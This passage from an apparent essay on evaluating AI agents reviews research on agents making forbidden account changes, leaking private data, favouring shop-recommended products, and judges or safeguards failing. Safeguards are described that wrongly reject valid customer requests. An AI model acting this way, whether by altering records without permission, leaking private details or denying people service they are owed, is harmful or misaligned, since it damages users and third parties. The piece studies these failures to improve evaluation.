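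A forbidden cancellation can end in a friendly exchange, which may explain why a judge that reads the conversation approves it. Im also tried a simple check without AI, which tested only whether the task called for a change to the data and whether one had occurred. It caught all 11. But the check works only if someone has already determined whether a change was allowed, and that is the point in dispute in a case like Lee's. The results are also a reason to be wary of using a second AI model to hear appeals, at least if it sees only the transcript.

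Safeguards also need testing. Without them, agents made forbidden changes in 19.3 percent of the airline conversations and 0.8 percent of the retail ones. Im added safeguards that checked the evidence before a change, sent rejected changes back for correction, or stopped the agent and handed the case to a human. None reduced forbidden changes by a statistically significant amount. In the cases Im traced, the safeguards rejected valid requests because the summary they relied on left out facts such as the order's status and whether the customer had logged in. A provider that installed such a safeguard might deny some customers what they were owed while believing it was protecting them.

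### Whether agents choose well for their users

The service tests concern an agent that serves a business's customers. A personal agent has to choose among options for the user, often with no rule that identifies the right one.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to study those choices. In each trial, an agent saw eight products in two rows of four and had to buy one. The researchers shuffled the positions at random and varied prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick". Because these changes were random, they must have caused the differences in what the agents bought. The products included toothpaste, staplers and washing machines, and the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

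A product's position on the page strongly affected how often the agents chose it. All three models chose products in the top row more often, but they differed in which columns they chose from most. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5 percent of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when the same product was in the middle of the top row. Telling the agents to ignore position did not remove the effect, and neither did replacing the web page with a plain list of data.

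For a product with a 10 percent chance of being bought, a "Sponsored" label lowered that chance to between 7.9 and 8.9 percent, depending on the model. An "Overall Pick" label raised it to 19.9 percent for GPT-4.1, 24.3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 42.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

These percentages come from a statistical model that gives each product a weight. A product's chance of being chosen is its weight divided by the total for all eight products. For Gemini, the "Overall Pick" label multiplied a product's weight by about 6.7. If a product had a weight of 10 out of a total of 100, the label would raise its chance of being chosen from 10 percent to roughly 43 percent (67 out of 157). Under the same model, a seller with the label could charge more than twice as much and Gemini would still be as likely to choose the product as it was without the label.

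The agents seem to have treated the "Sponsored" label as advertising and the shop's own recommendation as honest advice. But a shop may recommend a product for its own reasons, such as a higher commission. The agent would then be steering its user toward a product that serves the shop's interest, even though nobody had paid the agent's provider. A duty of loyalty that only banned payments to the provider would not cover this.

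Most of these choices cannot be called wrong, because the researchers gave the agents no preferences to satisfy. Some trials did have a right answer. When the products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper one about 9 percent of the time. When one product was rated just 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 28.7 percent of trials. Newer models generally made fewer of these errors, and the three tested are now more than a year old, so current agents may well do better.

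Updates can also make old results unreliable. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference for products in the bottom row became a preference for the top row. A user would have no reason to notice this change in their agent, though sellers may notice it sooner. Allouah and colleagues had an AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agents, without inventing features. In a quarter of the experiments, this significantly raised the product's share of purchases, by as much as 23.6 percentage points.

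In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), the businesses had agents as well. Customers' agents searched for businesses, messaged the businesses' agents, and paid for what they chose. The researchers measured how much customers gained from the deals. Agents running on the strongest models came close to the best possible result when the search worked perfectly, but did much worse as the market grew. All the models tended to accept the first proposal they received, which gave a fast reply 10 to 30 times the advantage of a better offer. A user might assume the agent had compared several offers when it had taken the first reasonable one.

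*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a study of AI agents that negotiate prices with each other, found that users got significantly different deals depending on which model represented them. If better models cost more, people who cannot afford them may also pay more for what their agents buy. Buyers would find this hard to detect because each sees only their own price.

### Effects on people outside the conversation

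The tests most directly relevant to Lee check whether an agent changed something it should have left alone. Cao's test checks "protected state", meaning data that must remain the same. Li and colleagues check, for example, that an agent refunding one customer has not altered another customer's record, and that an agent updating a car insurance claim has not changed the driver's coverage without permission. An agent that does either fails the task, even if it also did what the customer asked.

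This is good test design, but the headline score combines harm to others with every other kind of failure. An agent that does nothing and an agent that changes the wrong person's record both get zero. Li and colleagues' breakdown of failures can be used to separate them roughly. One category is the wrong update, in which the agent changes data but leaves it in the wrong state. Claude Opus 5 failed 33.5 percent of the time, and 2.0 percent of those failures were wrong updates, so wrong updates occurred in about 0.7 percent of all attempts. For GPT-5.4, the same calculation gives 2.9 percent. GPT-5.4 therefore made about four times as many wrong updates as Claude Opus 5, even though their average success rates were nearly the same, at 65.4 and 66.5 percent.

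The comparison is approximate. The researchers assigned each failure to a single category, so some harmful updates may be counted elsewhere, and a wrong update may affect the customer who made the request instead of a stranger. But the comparison shows how much a person in Lee's position could learn if researchers reported harmful actions separately.

An agent can also break a rule and still leave the final database correct. Im cites work by Rabinovich and colleagues, who found policy violations in 8 to 17 percent of the changes agents made in the airline test, even though the final data matched the answer key. For example, an agent could skip a required confirmation and happen to guess right for one customer, then guess wrong for the next.

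Revealing private information doesn't change a database, so tests for it have to examine what the agent writes. *PrivacyLens* (2024) gave AI models access to a user's messages and files and asked them to write something, such as an email, that did not require the private details. Even with instructions to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26 percent of cases and Llama 3 70B in about 39 percent. The models did better when asked whether sharing the information would be appropriate. An agent may therefore be able to explain why a home address is sensitive and still send it. These models are old, and the percentages should not be applied to current products, but Matt Robb and his buyer ran into the same gap between answering and acting, from opposite sides.

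In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that telling a model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower its rate of harmful action. Relying on an agent's awareness of other people as their main protection is therefore risky.

### What audits of decision systems report

Unlike agent evaluations, audits of systems that decide about people usually start by counting people and what happened to them, and they often compare groups.

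New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year. The auditor calculates the percentage of applicants the tool selects in each sex, race and ethnicity group, then divides it by the percentage for the group selected most often. If the tool selects 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The ratio does not establish that any particular rejection was wrong, but the auditor can use it to decide where to look.

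Investigators have measured wrongful refusals directly in health insurance. In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department published a review of a random sample of denials by private Medicare plans. Reviewers, including physicians, found that 13 percent of the denied requests for advance approval met Medicare's rules. Appeals give a less complete picture. According to the health research group KFF, patients appealed 11.7 percent of such denials in 2023, and the plans fully or partly reversed 81.7 percent of those they reconsidered. Out of 1,000 denials, that is about 117 appeals and 96 reversals. Appeals don't show how many of the other 883 denials were wrong, so a random sample that includes unappealed denials is valuable.

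European rules will require comparable work for some agents. The AI Act's high-risk uses include recruitment and assessing creditworthiness, and Nannini and colleagues describe draft standards for these uses on bias, accuracy and logging. They conclude that a high-risk agent does not currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider cannot trace. An agent that ranks job applicants would need a bias assessment, but one built on the same model to manage a household's bills probably would not.

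### What an evaluation would have to record

Existing agent tests could supply some of these figures with little extra work. The four outcomes in Im's simple check correspond closely to those of a decision about a person:

| | The agent made a change | The agent made no change |
|---|---|---|
| **The policy called for a change** | Correct action | False denial |
| **The policy forbade a change** | Wrongful action | Correct refusal |

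Suppose an agent handles 1,000 requests, of which 800 are valid and 200 are forbidden. It refuses 40 valid requests and carries out 30 forbidden ones. Its overall score is 93 percent, but it has wrongly refused 5 percent of the valid requests and carried out 15 percent of the forbidden ones. Now suppose that 300 of the valid requests came from people who speak with a strong accent, and that the agent refused 30 of these. The false denial rate for this group is 10 percent, compared with 2 percent for everyone else.

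The benchmarks' scores can hide false denials in particular. OpenRouter points out that an agent that refused every request would pass all the tasks in which refusal is correct. Reporting the two error rates separately would expose such an agent. Checking only whether anything changed can also miss errors, since an agent that cancels the wrong booking has still made a change when one was due. A useful record would therefore also note what changed and for whom.

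In Sierra's voice tests, agents completed 31 to 51 percent of tasks with clear audio, but only 26 to 38 percent under realistic conditions, which included noise, interruptions and callers' accents. Agents often misheard a name or an email address, could not confirm who was calling, and then failed the rest of the task. At a bank or an insurer, that would deny people service before anyone considered their request. To find out whether some callers experience more of these failures, researchers would have to compare accents while keeping the noise and the request the same.

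Comparing groups also takes many more trials than benchmarks usually have. *CAST* describes tau-trait, a variant of tau-bench that gives the simulated customers different personalities and is partly meant to test fairness. Tau-trait has 218 tasks, of which 20 concern remote medical care. If researchers divided those 20 evenly between two groups, one more failure would raise a group's failure rate by 10 percentage points. A study would need about 1,050 valid requests from each group to distinguish reliably between false denial rates of 5 and 8 percent, by the usual statistical standards. Repeating the same few tasks would only partly help, because it would show only how the groups fare on those tasks.

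To measure appeal outcomes, a simulation would have to continue after the agent's mistake and include someone who could discover it, object and wait for a reply. Shi and DiFranzo's audit found that public documents rarely describe a way to make such an appeal, so most benchmarks have little to simulate.

For Dana's case, researchers could build a household with a dozen regular payments, including a health plan that covers two adults, and tell the agent to cut costs. They would run it many times and record:

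- whether the agent changed or ended the plan, and whether it asked Dana first;
- whether its question mentioned that Lee would lose cover;
- when Lee found out, and from whom;
- whether Lee's objection reached someone who could restore the plan, how long that took, and what Lee lost in the meantime;
- which model and settings the agent used, so that others could repeat the test after an update.

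They could then calculate pass^k for a result that matters to Lee, that the agent never ended anyone's cover without their agreement. They could also change who Lee is, for example to a husband, an elderly parent or a lodger, to see whether the agent took some relationships more seriously than others.

The hardest part of making such a test would be writing the answer key. An airline's policy determines whether a customer may cancel, but no document specifies the right way to reduce Dana's costs. Researchers would have to ask many people in similar situations what they would want, and those people would sometimes disagree, though they would probably agree that the agent should mention Lee. A test could start by grading only the actions on which nearly everyone agrees.

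### Simulated people and real ones

All of this assumes that an AI model can play Dana and Lee convincingly. The simulated customer in Li and colleagues' tests is cooperative, has a fixed goal, and supplies facts when the agent asks for them. Real customers forget their booking numbers, change their minds, get angry or give up. An agent that depends on clear answers could score well in the simulation but serve people badly when they are ill, frightened or writing in a second language. These people may also have the most to lose.

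Simulated customers also make mistakes. OpenRouter reports that its simulated customer sometimes ends the conversation too early, reveals its hidden instructions or keeps a stuck agent talking until the run times out. Replacing the model that plays the customer changes every agent's score. Li and colleagues had AI judges check 19,390 of their simulated customers' messages for statements that the task did not support. Two people who reviewed a sample of 120 largely confirmed the judges' approvals, but agreed much less often about the messages the judges had faulted. This makes it difficult to measure how often simulated customers make mistakes.

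This problem especially affects comparisons between groups. A model told to play an elderly man or a recent immigrant may produce a stereotype, and how the agent treats a stereotype is poor evidence of how it treats real people in that group. A simulation also cannot show whether a real Lee would open the insurer's letter, understand it and have the energy to object. A simulated person cannot feel the loss, so researchers have to decide how serious it is.

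The objection that simulations may not resemble real life is much stronger against good results than against bad ones. If an agent cancels a simulated partner's health cover in five of 20 runs, nobody should offer it to real households on the assumption that real partners will fare better. But an agent that never cancels the cover in simulation may still do so in real life. Simulation also has an ethical advantage, since researchers cannot deliberately let an agent cancel real people's insurance to see what happens.

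A provider could check the good results the way the inspector general checked Medicare denials. It could draw a random sample of completed cancellations and give independent reviewers the instruction and the record of what the agent did. The reviewers could then ask the users whether they had wanted the result. The insurer would have to contact the other people on each policy, because the provider may not know who they are. Five hundred cases would be too few to compare groups precisely. But if one cancellation in 50 had left someone without cover they wanted to keep, a sample of that size should include about ten such people, including some who had never complained because they did not yet know they had lost it.
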